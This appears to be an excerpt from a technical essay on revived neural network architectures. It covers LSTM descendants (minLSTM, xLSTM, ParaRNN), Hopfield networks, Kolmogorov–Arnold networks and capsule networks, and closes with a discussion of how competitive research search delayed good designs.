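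The figure of 3,360 is much less certain than the factors measured in the experiments, because it is extrapolated about 100,000 times beyond the largest runs. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller and the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint, the range would be 17 to 2.16 million. The remaining gap to Ho's 22,000 is therefore not a serious discrepancy, and Ho's figure may be too high. Parker Whitfill has argued that the approach behind it could overstate progress by about a factor of ten, because better methods and larger budgets arrived together.

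These experiments used a single-layer LSTM and did not test later variants such as the GRU or xLSTM. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers, which did worse at every size, but stacked LSTMs had done much better than single-layer ones in speech recognition, and Google Translate used eight layers. Backpropagation covered only 32 tokens at a time. The team found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap. This is a serious possibility, since tuning alone lowered the LSTM's perplexity by 11 points in Melis's comparison. However, a gap that widens from 7.9 to 29 would be hard to close by tuning unless the right settings also changed the slope.

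A scale-dependent advantage also makes the speed of progress harder to measure. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. If a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer on a budget that grows at that rate, its gain over the LSTM rises by about 63% a year without any new invention, while its gain over an ordinary dense transformer stays at a factor of about two.

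### Which changes affect the exponent

Before this study, most of the evidence suggested that architecture has little effect on scaling exponents. Joel Hestness and colleagues reported this in 2017, and Yamini Bansal and colleagues found the same for machine translation in 2022. Theorists have also tended to explain the exponents by properties of the data. The Hestness and Bansal results are partly compatible with Gundlach's, because both teams measured how error falls with more training data rather than with more compute. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol had already found in 2021 that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech recordings. The near-identical exponents of the modern and retro transformers suggest that most changes to an architecture shift the curve without making it steeper.

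The LSTM's fixed-size state is a plausible cause of its flatter curve, because a better model has to use more of the text it has read. In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) argue that plain recurrent networks have a capacity problem separate from the vanishing gradient. They measured the number of independent directions in which past inputs can still noticeably change the current state. In a network with 200 units, this number levelled off far below 200, even when special weights preserved the size of the gradient. With these weights, the network could not add two marked numbers from a sequence of 100. Another network, which had room in its state for every input and only shifted each old input one place along, solved the task at lengths of 100 and 250. Like a transformer, it keeps each input in its own place. Dobson and Ragni tested only toy tasks and no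 LSTMs, so their result is only a hint about how LSTMs handle language.

### The minimal LSTM

The most direct cure for slow training is to remove whatever makes the steps wait. Feng's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who had helped to explain the vanishing gradient in 1994. They started from the LSTM's formulas and deleted the previous output from the gates and the candidate. The hyperbolic tangents, which had kept that feedback within bounds, could then go as well. Finally they removed the output gate, after which the cell's content and its output are the same thing. What remains is the minLSTM:

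fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ), iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ)

hₜ = fₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ W₃xₜ

In the minLSTM, the new state is a linear function of the old one, so a parallel scan can compute all the states together, as in Mamba. When the input and the state have the same size, the minLSTM has 38% as many weights as the LSTM. It needs about 88% more memory than the LSTM during training because the program stores more intermediate results.

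After the deletion, a minLSTM gate depends on the current token but not on the memory, so it cannot respond differently to a closing bracket depending on whether a bracket is open. Stacking layers partly makes up for this, since the second layer's input is the output of the first, which reflects earlier tokens. In a test that required reproducing marked tokens scattered among filler, minLSTM's accuracy was 37.6% with one layer, 85.7% with two and 96.0% with three. Mamba's selective layer reached 99.8%, while S4 layers, which process every token the same way, reached at most 57.0%.

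The minLSTM averaged 78.1 on records of simulated walking and hopping robots, where 100 is an expert's performance. A transformer built for such tasks averaged 76.4, and a version of Mamba averaged 78.8. The only language test was to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. The minLSTM reached a loss of 1.555, Mamba 1.575 and a transformer 1.547. The transformer needed 2,000 training steps to reach its loss, and the minLSTM needed 625.

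These results show that the simplified network can learn, but not that it can compete with the transformer in a large language model. Shakespeare's works are a tiny dataset, and the team had only older GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory. Feng and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold at larger scales because the minLSTM resembles other recurrent models that do well there. This still needs to be tested, because in Gundlach's curves the ordinary LSTM also looks much closer to the transformer at small scale than at larger scales.

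The minimal design was not entirely new either. Feng and colleagues also simplified the GRU, and they note that the result is the same as a layer Martin and Cundy trained with a parallel scan in 2017, but without an activation function.

### xLSTM

In 2024 Maximilian Beck, Hochreiter and colleagues published the extended LSTM (xLSTM), a more ambitious redesign that changes both the gates and the memory.

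An ordinary LSTM input gate never exceeds 1, so a cell that has already stored something with a gate near 1 cannot give a more important item a larger weight later. xLSTM uses an exponential gate, which has no upper limit, and divides the cell's weighted sum by a running total of the weights. Suppose a cell stores a 4 with a gate of exp(0) = 1, then a 10 with a gate of exp(2) = 7.4, and forgets nothing. The weighted average is (4 × 1 + 10 × 7.4) / 8.4, or about 9.3, which is close to the later item. With two ordinary gates near 1, it would be about 7. An xLSTM gate still has to set an item's weight when the item arrives, whereas a transformer's softmax weighs stored items against the current query.

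The second change replaces the single number in each cell with a matrix:

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ

This is the fast-weight memory of 1991 with the LSTM's forget and input gates. The network reads it with a query, as linear attention does.

xLSTM comes in two kinds of cell. The sLSTM keeps the feedback from the previous output and must therefore run step by step. The mLSTM has the matrix memory, drops the feedback and trains in parallel. In the original experiments, as Feng and colleagues report, a network made only of mLSTM cells did about as well as one with an sLSTM layer for every seven mLSTM layers, and sometimes better. The xLSTM model with seven billion weights that the team released in 2025 has no sLSTM cells at all.

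### Training the nonlinear LSTM in parallel

The minLSTM and the mLSTM both give up the original LSTM's nonlinear feedback, which lets a network carry out as many dependent calculations as there are tokens. Transformers and most linear recurrent networks cannot do this, because each layer adds only a limited number of dependent steps, however long the text. This matters for tasks such as tracking the pieces on a chessboard from a list of moves. Two recent approaches therefore keep the nonlinear network and change how it is trained.

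*ParaRNN* (2025), by Federico Danieli and four colleagues, uses Newton's method for solving equations, which is more than 300 years old. The program starts with a guess for all the states at once. Near each guess, it replaces the nonlinear update with a straight-line approximation, which turns the whole sequence into a linear recurrence that a parallel scan can solve. The solution becomes the next guess.

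A toy network with the update hₜ = hₜ₋₁²/4 + 1 and a starting state of 0 illustrates this. Its first three states are 1, 1.25 and 1.391. With an initial guess of 1 for all three, the first round gives 1, 1.25 and 1.375, and the second gives the exact values. In the worst case the method needs as many rounds as there are steps, so it helps only if the guesses improve quickly. For a network with many units, the straight-line approximation involves a matrix at every step, so the scan takes a lot of computation unless the units have few connections to each other.

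Danieli and colleagues conclude that even classical recurrent networks, trained this way, are competitive with modern architectures and train as efficiently. If independent experiments confirm this, the nonlinear feedback itself was not what limited the LSTM. However, solving the equations in parallel doesn't change the gradient, which still passes through every step and can still vanish or explode.

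*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) avoids sending gradients back through the sequence by training a recurrent network to reproduce a transformer's memory. The transformer compresses the text up to a certain point into a memory of fixed size. A second transformer predicts each later token from this memory and the tokens in between, so the first learns to keep what will matter later, such as a character's personality, and leave out the rest. The recurrent network then learns to produce the memory at the next point from the memory at the current point and the next token. All these steps can be trained at the same time.

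When the recurrent network later runs on its own, its small errors add up and its memory drifts from the teacher's. A second training phase corrects this by running the network on its own memories. This phase goes step by step, but the team treats it as brief fine-tuning.

The experiments were small, with each run limited to one day on one GPU. The baseline was the same kind of recurrent network trained by ordinary backpropagation through all the steps. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the new method needed about as much text as the baseline but far fewer consecutive operations. In generating handwritten digits pixel by pixel, the new method also learned from less data and produced recognisable digits, which the baseline did not. In a test of tracking changes to a stack of items, the recurrent network did worse than its transformer teacher on sequences of the length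 used in training, but much better on longer ones.

The team left out ordinary transformers as a different kind of model, so the experiments do not show whether such a network can compete with one. The method worked for networks with LSTM-style gates, but not for ordinary stacked LSTMs, whose memory is spread over several layers. The method also needs a transformer to train the LSTM's successor, and the team expects the network to need more of the older kind of training to surpass its teacher.

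### The xLSTM scaling study

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for any descendant of the LSTM, that the best xLSTM model had a lower loss than the best transformer at every level of compute. They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTM models, with 80 million to seven billion weights, on two billion to two trillion tokens. The largest run took 8.5 × 10²² operations, several times the compute to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves.

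Beck and colleagues also looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss for each compute budget. At these best sizes, transformers and xLSTM models with the same number of weights had nearly the same loss. But the best xLSTM model for a given budget was larger, because it uses less compute to combine information from different positions. This difference in size seems to explain xLSTM's advantage. With longer sequences, the best size for a transformer fell markedly, while the best size for an xLSTM model hardly changed. After a prompt of 16,000 tokens, xLSTM models took 30% to 50% less time to begin answering than transformers of the same size.

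Hochreiter is an author of this study, and he and Beck belong to NXAI, the Austrian company that develops xLSTM. Both architectures used the training recipe from the earlier xLSTM model, which may have favoured xLSTM. The transformers followed Llama 2, a 2023 design with full attention in every layer and none of the efficiency techniques that newer models use. But their best size grew with compute at the rate an independent study had found, so they were probably not badly trained. The larger limitation is that Beck and colleagues compared only the loss. A model can have a low average loss and still recall particular facts poorly, as Mamba and DeltaNet did, and the mLSTM has the same kind of fixed-size state.

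Badger's experiments at IBM are less favourable to recurrent models, though they did not include xLSTM. Badger compared a Llama 2 transformer, Mamba-2 and a new recurrent design at sizes that ran about equally fast on the same GPUs. The new design learned slightly less efficiently than the transformer, and Mamba-2 did worse than both. With the same number of weights, Mamba-2 was only slightly behind the transformer, but it ran much more slowly. Beck's comparison counts operations, so it leaves out such differences in speed. In a test of extracting facts from web pages, the transformer scored 21.1, the new design 3.5 and Mamba-2 2.3.

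Beck's result seems to contradict Gundlach's, in which the LSTM falls further behind with every increase in compute. Text length explains much of the disagreement. In a standard transformer layer, the ratio of attention's compute to the rest of the layer's is roughly the sequence length divided by 12 times the layer's width. Gundlach's largest transformer had a width of 256 and read 128 tokens at a time, so attention added only about 4% to the compute, and a more efficient replacement could have saved almost nothing. In most of Beck's experiments, the models read 8,192 tokens at a time. At that length, attention adds about two thirds at a width of 1,024 but only a sixth at a width of 4,096, which suggests that xLSTM's advantage in compute should shrink in larger models unless the texts get longer too.

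The two studies also tested very different networks. Gundlach's LSTM was a single layer with one number per cell. An xLSTM model stacks many layers, has a matrix in each memory, and alternates its recurrent layers with feedforward layers like a transformer's. The two results can therefore both be right. The LSTM of 2017 was much less efficient than the transformer, while xLSTM roughly matches the transformer in average prediction and does somewhat better on long texts. Neither study shows which of the changes produced the improvement. Orvieto and colleagues had found that even a plain recurrent layer does surprisingly well inside a modern network, and the claim in *ParaRNN* is consistent with that finding. It would help to compare, at several scales, a deep modern network built with ordinary LSTM cells and a transformer that is otherwise the same.

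### How much of the LSTM is left

| Part of the LSTM | minLSTM | mLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that changes by addition | kept | kept |
| Forget gate | kept | kept |
| Input gate | kept | exponential |
| Output gate | removed | kept |
| Gates that read the previous output | removed | removed |
| Hyperbolic tangents | removed | removed |
| One number per memory cell | kept | replaced by a matrix |

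Both designs keep the additive cell of 1997 and the forget gate of 2000. A reader of those two papers who knew about parallel scans could have derived the minLSTM by deleting terms. It is a true revival of the LSTM, but so far an unproven one. The mLSTM has much better results but is less clearly an LSTM. Its memory comes from fast weights, its queries and keys are those of attention, and without the recurrent feedback its gates do what Mamba's step size does, so it could equally be described as linear attention with a forget gate.

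The recurrent layers of large hybrids such as Kimi K3 also contain the LSTM's forget gate, a learned factor that sets how much of the old memory to keep. The LSTM as a whole has not returned to the largest language models.

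## Old architectures whose return stalled or is disputed

Some old designs have attracted wide interest again without replacing the designs already in use. A stalled design may be worse than its rivals, or it may still lack something it needs, as convolutional networks did in 2000. Only some kinds of experiment can show which is true.

### Hopfield networks and attention

In 1982 the American physicist John Hopfield published a network that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Shun'ichi Amari had described a similar one in Japan ten years earlier. Each of the network's d units is either +1 or −1, and every state s of the network has an energy. Without constants, it is

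E = −Σᵢ (xᵢ·s)²

where the xᵢ are the stored patterns. The overlap xᵢ·s equals d if the state matches the pattern exactly and is usually close to zero if the two are unrelated. The network flips any unit whose flip lowers the energy, and stops when there is none.

Suppose a network of eight units stores two patterns, one that is +1 everywhere and one that is +1 in the first half and −1 in the second. The current state equals the first pattern except that unit 1 is wrong. The overlaps are 6 and −2, so the energy is −(36 + 4) = −40. Correcting unit 1 changes the overlaps to 8 and 0 and lowers the energy to −64. Flipping any other unit instead would raise the energy to −32 or −16, so the network corrects the error and then stays there.

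The weights that produce this behaviour are the sum of the products xᵢxᵢᵀ. A fast-weight memory that used each pattern as both key and value would hold the same matrix and have the same interference between patterns. A Hopfield network with d units can hold about 0.138d random patterns if small errors are acceptable, which is about 14 patterns for 100 units.

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, attribute the limit to an energy that falls too slowly as the state approaches a pattern. They replace the square of the overlap between state and pattern with a higher power. Two random patterns of 100 units typically overlap by about 10, while a perfect match gives 100. Squaring makes the match count 100 times as much as the chance overlap, and the fourth power makes it count 10,000 times as much. Krotov and Hopfield acknowledge that other researchers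 had studied very similar models. Most of that work dates from the 1980s, so the improved version was itself a revival.

*On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil et al., 2017) went further and used an exponential. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl et al., 2020), work led by Sepp Hochreiter, then let the units take any value instead of only +1 and −1, so that backpropagation could train a network containing such a memory.

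| Version | Function of the overlap | Random patterns it can store |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield, 1982 | square | about 0.138d |
| Krotov and Hopfield, 2016 | n-th power | proportional to dⁿ⁻¹ |
| Demircigil and colleagues, 2017 | exponential | up to 2^(d/2) |
| Ramsauer and colleagues, 2020 | exponential, continuous units | at least proportional to c^((d−1)/4) |

For 100 units, 2^(d/2) is about a million billion patterns, but at that limit the network can no longer repair even slightly damaged ones. If it stores fewer patterns, though still a number that grows exponentially with d, it can repair nearly as much damage as the 1982 network. In the last row, c depends on the settings, and the guaranteed capacity is low when d is small. With one setting from the 2020 paper, the guaranteed capacity is about 11 patterns in 75 dimensions, where 0.138d is about 10. In 128 dimensions, a common size for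 an attention head, it is about 460, while 0.138d is about 18.

The energy of the 2020 version, again without constants, is

E = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·s) + ½ s·s

where β sets how strongly the best match dominates. One step of gradient descent on this energy, with a step size of 1, gives the new state

s′ = Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·s) xᵢ / Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·s)

This update is softmax attention, with the state as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values. If the memory stores (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the state is (0.8, 0.2), a β of 5 moves the state to about (0.95, 0.05), close to the first pattern. A β of 1 moves it to about (0.65, 0.35), closer to the average of the two. Transformers set β to one divided by the square root of the key's dimension.

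The match is exact only for a simplified transformer. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) specifies a single attention head that uses its inputs directly. A real head first multiplies its inputs by separate learned matrices to obtain queries, keys and values, so it outputs a mixture of values rather than an improved query. The layer also runs once instead of repeating until it settles.

This work mostly explained an existing architecture rather than reviving an old one. The transformer was three years old by then, and Ramsauer and colleagues describe it as an extension of the memory networks of 2014 and 2015, which also compared a query with stored items. Their theory helps describe what attention heads do. The energy has low points at single patterns, at averages of similar patterns and at the average of all patterns. They found that heads in a transformer's first layers mostly average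 over all patterns, while those in higher layers average over smaller groups.

"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" also introduced new layers based on the theory. These set records on three of four tasks in which a label applies to a whole collection of items, on classifying people's immune receptors, on a set of small benchmark problems and on two drug-design datasets. These tasks are all specialised, and since the layers perform a form of attention, the results are little evidence of whether the Hopfield view adds anything to it.

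A better test would use a feature that follows from the energy function and that ordinary attention lacks, such as applying several updates in a row. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* proposes another such feature, which is to replace the softmax. The softmax gives every stored item some weight, so retrieval is only approximate and can blend several memories. The replacements can give irrelevant items zero weight, which makes exact retrieval possible. If layers with either feature beat standard attention in a large language model at equal compute, Hopfield's design would have returned as an architecture.

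Research on these memories is active, but much of it is about understanding other systems. *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020), also by Krotov and Hopfield, examines how a brain could have such a memory, since the higher powers require three or more neurons to interact at once. Their solution uses extra neurons and ordinary pairwise connections. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) increases the number of memories those extra neurons can support. *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) cites several recent papers that treat diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, as associative memories.

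### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In 1957 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, building on work with his student Vladimir Arnold, proved a surprising theorem. Addition is the only operation on several variables that one needs to build any continuous function of n variables between 0 and 1. Functions of a single variable do the rest:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_qp(x_p))

with 2n + 1 terms in the outer sum. Multiplication shows how this can work. Since xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, a program can multiply two numbers using only sums, differences and a function that squares one number.

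The formula looks like a network with one hidden layer, as Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out in 1987. Two years later, Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio at MIT argued that the theorem was irrelevant to learning. The inner functions φ are the same for every f, but they are extremely jagged, and mathematicians had already proved that smooth ones cannot work in general, even when f itself is smooth. The outer functions Φ depend on f and can be as hard to learn as f itself. Learning from examples relies on similar inputs having similar outputs, so examples of a jagged function are of little help. Věra Kůrková replied in 1991 that smooth functions suffice for an approximation, but this takes many more of them, which gives up the formula's main attraction. *RPN* (2024) notes that several groups built networks on the theorem anyway.

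Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, made the idea popular. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, each connection has its own learned function instead of a single weight, and the units only add. *KAN-Dreamer* (2025) gives the usual form of such a function:

φ(x) = w₁ b(x) + w₂ Σₖ cₖ Bₖ(x)

Here b is a fixed smooth curve, and each Bₖ is a small bump at one place along the x-axis. Training adjusts the heights cₖ of the bumps, and their sum, called a spline, can take almost any smooth shape. The network in *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) has two inputs, five hidden units and two outputs, so it has 20 connections, each with its own learned function. With cubic splines on a grid of five intervals, each function has eight heights, so the network has 160 heights, compared with 20 weights in an ordinary network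 with the same layout.

Liu and colleagues answered the 1989 objection by giving up the theorem's two-layer form. They allow any number of layers and assume that functions in science are usually smooth and built from simple parts. That assumption is reasonable for physics, but Kolmogorov's proof doesn't cover deeper networks of smooth functions, so the theorem inspires the design but no longer provides a guarantee.

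"KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks" predicts that, on functions that suit the design, the error falls with the fourth power of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters divides the error by 16. A KAN with about 200 parameters predicted a property of mathematical knots with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for an earlier DeepMind network with about 300,000, though DeepMind presumably had no reason to keep its network small. After training, a person can often replace the learned curves with familiar functions such as a sine or a square, which turns the network into a formula. The paper also reports that KANs usually trained ten times more slowly than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters.

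Runpeng Yu and two colleagues in Singapore soon ran a fairer comparison, giving both kinds of network equal numbers of parameters or operations. The KAN did better only at representing formulas. Ordinary networks were generally better at recognising images, text and sound and at standard machine-learning problems. When the researchers used splines as the functions of an ordinary network's units, it matched or beat the KAN on formulas too. The advantage apparently came from the splines, and placing them on the connections added little.

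Even the evidence on physical equations, where KANs should do best, is mixed. Khemraj Shukla and colleagues found in 2024 that the original spline version was less accurate and less efficient than ordinary networks. Versions built from polynomials did about as well as ordinary networks, but sometimes failed to converge, depending on the random starting weights. *SW-KAN* (2026), which proposes a new version, cites other experiments in which KANs trained faster than ordinary networks and solved equations for the deformation of solids more accurately.

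By 2026 researchers had replaced the splines with wavelets, several families of polynomials and other curves. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) points out that this choice largely determines what a KAN can represent and the resources it needs to run. The number of variants makes the idea hard to refute, because the failure of one is little evidence against the others. It also makes isolated successes less convincing, since some variants will beat an ordinary network on some small task through luck or better tuning. Most applications are still small and scientific or financial, such as the pricing of catastrophe bonds in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026). None of the large language models described in earlier sections uses KAN layers.

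Slow software has held KANs back. In 2025 Matthew Raffel and Lizhong Chen examined a transformer with KAN layers that needed about as many operations as a standard one but took over a hundred times as long to train. Most of the slowdown came from the way the program moved data in and out of memory, and they removed most of that delay. But slow software can't explain cases where a KAN performs worse than an ordinary network with the same number of parameters, even when both take as long as they need. On present evidence, KANs are useful for finding formulas but are a poor general replacement for ordinary layers. A comparison at several scales, with both designs equally well tuned, would change this assessment if the KAN's error on text or photographs fell faster as compute grew.

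### Capsule networks

Geoffrey Hinton has long disliked the pooling layers in convolutional networks. These layers keep the strongest response in a small region and discard its exact position, so a later layer may detect a mouth and two eyes but not whether they are arranged as a face. In 1979 Hinton published experiments on how people mentally divide objects into parts, and in 1999 he and two colleagues proposed a network that would parse an image into a tree of parts and wholes, much as one parses a sentence using a grammar. A 2011 paper introduced the name "capsule".

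Capsule networks attracted attention with CapsNet, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton built at Google and described in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017). A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's length, which a squashing function keeps below 1, gives the probability that a certain object or part is present, and its direction describes properties such as position, size and slant. Each capsule multiplies its output by learned matrices to predict the output of every capsule in the next layer. For example, a capsule that detects a mouth at a certain angle predicts a face at a matching angle.

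The network then uses routing by agreement to decide which whole each part belongs to. Suppose a mouth capsule and a nose capsule can send their output to a face capsule or a house capsule. Both parts predict (2, 0) for the face. For the house, one predicts (2, 0) and the other (−2, 0). At first each part sends half of its output to each whole. The face's input is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which the squashing function reduces to 0.8, while the house's predictions cancel to 0. The network multiplies each prediction by the squashed input of its whole, which gives an agreement of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for the face and 0 for the house. A softmax turns these scores into new shares of 83% and 17%. After another round, 97% of each part's output goes to the face.

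On MNIST, the CapsNet with three rounds of routing misread 0.25% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with more than four times as many parameters. The CapsNet's lead was wider on harder versions of the task. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, its error rate was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network. On digits slanted and stretched in ways neither network had seen in training, the CapsNet got 79% right and a convolutional network of similar size got 66%.

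Routing contributed less to the MNIST result than its fame suggests. A single round leaves all shares equal, which amounts to no routing, yet the CapsNet then misread only 0.29% of digits, four more in 10,000 than with three rounds. Part of the gain came from a second training task, redrawing the digit from the winning capsule's output. Without this task, three rounds were no better than one. Routing did matter for overlapping digits, where one round left an error of 7.5%.

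CapsNet had much more difficulty with photographs. It was tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, put the submitted version's error at 15.7% and compared that result to those of early convolutional networks. The published version combined seven networks and reached an error of 10.6%. Sabour and her colleagues suspected that the backgrounds were the cause, because a CapsNet tries to account for everything in an image.

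The number of weights in a CapsNet also grows very quickly with the size of the image. The CapsNet for digits has 1,152 capsules in its first capsule layer and about 1.5 million weights between these and the ten output capsules. With the same layout, sorting photographs of 224 × 224 pixels into 1,000 classes would require about 346,000 capsules in that layer and 44 billion weights, more than 700 times as many weights as in all of AlexNet. Later versions used layouts that needed fewer weights. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) found no capsule network that classified more than 60.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly on the first guess. A single AlexNet had reached about 59% in 2012, and the best networks were above 90% by 2023. Schneider's survey *What comes after transformers?* (2024) still lists capsules among the ideas that work on simple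 datasets but not on ImageNet.

### Bad luck with hardware, or a bad design?

*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019), by two Google researchers who had worked with capsules, argues that unusual designs such as capsules are harder to explore because chips such as GPUs favour a small set of large, hand-tuned operations, a case of the hardware lottery. A 2019 blog post with the same title summarises their experience. Convolutional capsules ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and on Google's own chips. Tools that generate code for new operations did not solve this. Even for a standard convolution, one result was still eight times slower than it should have been after an hour of searching. The fastest option was to build the capsule layer from existing operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times as much data as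 necessary.

This explains why experiments with capsules were slow and expensive, but not why routing failed to improve accuracy in the experiments that people completed. Inyoung Paik and two colleagues reported in 2019 that the routing procedures they tested did not improve image classification, and that deeper capsule networks were no more accurate. Jindong Gu and Volker Tresp found in 2020 that removing the routing even made a network better at recognising slanted and stretched digits, the task on which the CapsNet had seemed to do well.

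Mitterreiter and colleagues looked for the reason in 121 capsule networks of different shapes. If the networks built a tree of parts and wholes, a part would belong to different wholes in different images. But in a typical digit-trained network with five capsule layers, the capsules in the second and third layers nearly always sent their output to the same one or two targets, whatever the image showed. In the fourth layer, 63% of the capsules were dead, meaning they hardly responded to any image. In other experiments the share rose to 84%.

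A dead capsule cannot recover because the gradient for its weights is proportional to its output, and the gradient for its output is proportional to its weights, so once both are tiny neither changes. Experts that a gate never selects have a similar problem, but a balancing loss prevents it by keeping them in use. Attention avoids the problem because each receiving position divides its weights among the inputs, so every position receives a full share. In a capsule network, each part instead divides its output among the wholes, and a whole can end up with almost nothing. Networks in which every capsule sent equal shares to all the wholes classified images more accurately than those with routing, because they used all their weights.

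These results count against routing by agreement as Sabour and colleagues defined it, and faster chips would not fix its problems. They count much less against Hinton's older idea, since the CapsNet never built the tree of parts that was supposed to make capsules work. Slow tools may also have discouraged people from trying other ways to build it. Hinton proposed one in 2021, GLOM, which doesn't use routing. Showing that capsules are held back by hardware would require a routing procedure that beats equal shares on photographs with the same number of weights, and whose connections change with what the image contains. Small networks would be enough for this test, and existing chips can train them, even if slowly.

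## What the delays show about competitive search

Thousands of researchers and some of the world's richest companies are looking for better neural network architectures. Many people conclude that a much better one can't be within reach, because somebody would already have found it and put it to use. This argument has three stated premises: many able people are searching, a better design would bring its finder money and fame, and trying a new design costs little. It also needs an unstated premise, that a cheap trial shows whether a design is good.

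Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended a more careful version in a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2021. He claimed that a single idea rarely produces a giant jump where many people are already making steady progress, and that problems worth a lot of money usually attract many people. He did not claim that competition had already found every good design. In his view, a new approach nearly always starts out worse than the old one, and in an important field people notice it and invest in it well before it pulls ahead. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) explains that anyone who can build an impressive thing today could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier. Christiano meant this as a prediction about what usually happens, and he still saw a chance of about 30% that AI would make the world economy double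 within one year without first doubling more slowly over four years.

Christiano's version applies only to crowded fields. He thought that even language modelling in 2021 was not very competitive, because it was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry, and he expected the work that leads to world-changing AI to be far more crowded. He and Yudkowsky applied this condition to EfficientZero, a new program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play, perhaps a quarter of what its closest predecessor needed. Yudkowsky considered it a large jump in an important line of research. Christiano replied that few people had worked on this task, and he guessed that results on it had improved two- to fourfold in each of the preceding years anyway.

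Yudkowsky expects the decisive idea to come from an area that hardly anyone is exploring, and thinks that people can overlook a possibility for any length of time. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide worked on machine translation, and that most of them were applying existing techniques to another language or looking for a tiny improvement to publish. If he is right, the number of people in a field is a poor indicator of how many are searching for something new.

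Critics also objected that whether a field is crowded depends on where one draws its boundaries. Deep learning was crowded in 2019, but only a few groups were working on linear recurrent layers, so the success of those layers could count as a modest step in a crowded field or a big one in a nearly empty field. A fairer test is to take tasks that many people were already trying to improve and compare when a design first beat the alternatives with when it could have.

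### What each design was waiting for

The last column of the table estimates how much earlier each design could have won with the machines, data and published components of its time.

| Design | First description | First clear win | What was missing | Avoidable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 2011 | training by backpropagation, labelled data, fast chips | about 2 years, on photographs |
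| Rectified linear unit | 1969 | 2012 | networks deep enough to benefit | probably some years in the 2000s |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2009 | forget gate, CTC, faster processors | up to 3 years |
| Sparse mixtures of experts | 1991 | 2017 | huge datasets, fast chips, running only a few experts | perhaps 4 years |
| State-space layers | 1960 | 2021 | a trainable layer, good starting values, GPUs | perhaps 4 years |
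| Fast weights with the delta rule | 1991 | 2024 | a parallel training method, demand for long texts | up to 3 years |
| Capsule networks | 2011 | none | a routing method that improves accuracy | none known |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | 1987 | none, except on formulas | unclear | none known |

If researchers knew about a design but lacked the computing power to use it, the delay is not evidence that they failed to search thoroughly. In 1989 nobody could have trained a network of LeNet-5's size in a reasonable time, and the LSTM that won the handwriting contests would have needed years of computing on 1997 hardware.

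Computers of the time could run other designs, but these lacked a component. Whether the delay counts against competitive search depends on whether that component already existed. Nobody had invented CTC before 2006, so its absence until then reflects the difficulty of invention. But backpropagation had been in print for ten years when Fukushima published the neocognitron without it, and DeltaNet ran slowly because it didn't use a matrix method from 1985. In both cases researchers failed to connect two published ideas. The training tricks that Karpathy added to the 1989 digit network fall in between, because most of them were not in print in 1989 but a patient experimenter could have found them.

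When a design was complete and feasible to run, its neglect was entirely a failure of the search. The five architectures in the table that eventually won waited a combined 163 years. Better-informed researchers could have avoided perhaps 16 of those years, or about a tenth. That fraction makes the search look better than it was, because the count for state-space layers starts in 1960, decades before anyone wanted to build a network from Kalman's equations. The absolute figures are more informative, since in each case a rival who had recognised the design at once could have had it two to four years before everyone else.

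Hindsight probably inflates even these estimates. Someone looking back at 2013 knows that sparse experts were worth trying, but a researcher at the time had to pick them out from hundreds of other suggestions, most of which led nowhere.

### What a cheap trial can miss

Having many searchers makes up for unreliable trials only if the searchers don't all make the same error. Suppose a trial has a one in five chance of showing that a better design is better. If ten teams try the design and their luck is independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But if the design's advantage appears only in large models and every team tests small ones, they will all miss it, however many teams there are.

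Neural network researchers have shared such errors. The transformer's lead over the LSTM was much smaller in the easier of Gundlach's comparisons than in the harder one, and the ReLU made no visible difference in a network of the size used in 1989. Melis and colleagues showed that many researchers also compared new designs with poorly tuned old ones. Small trials can also overstate a design's merit, as when MiniMax's hybrid matched full attention until the company enlarged it.

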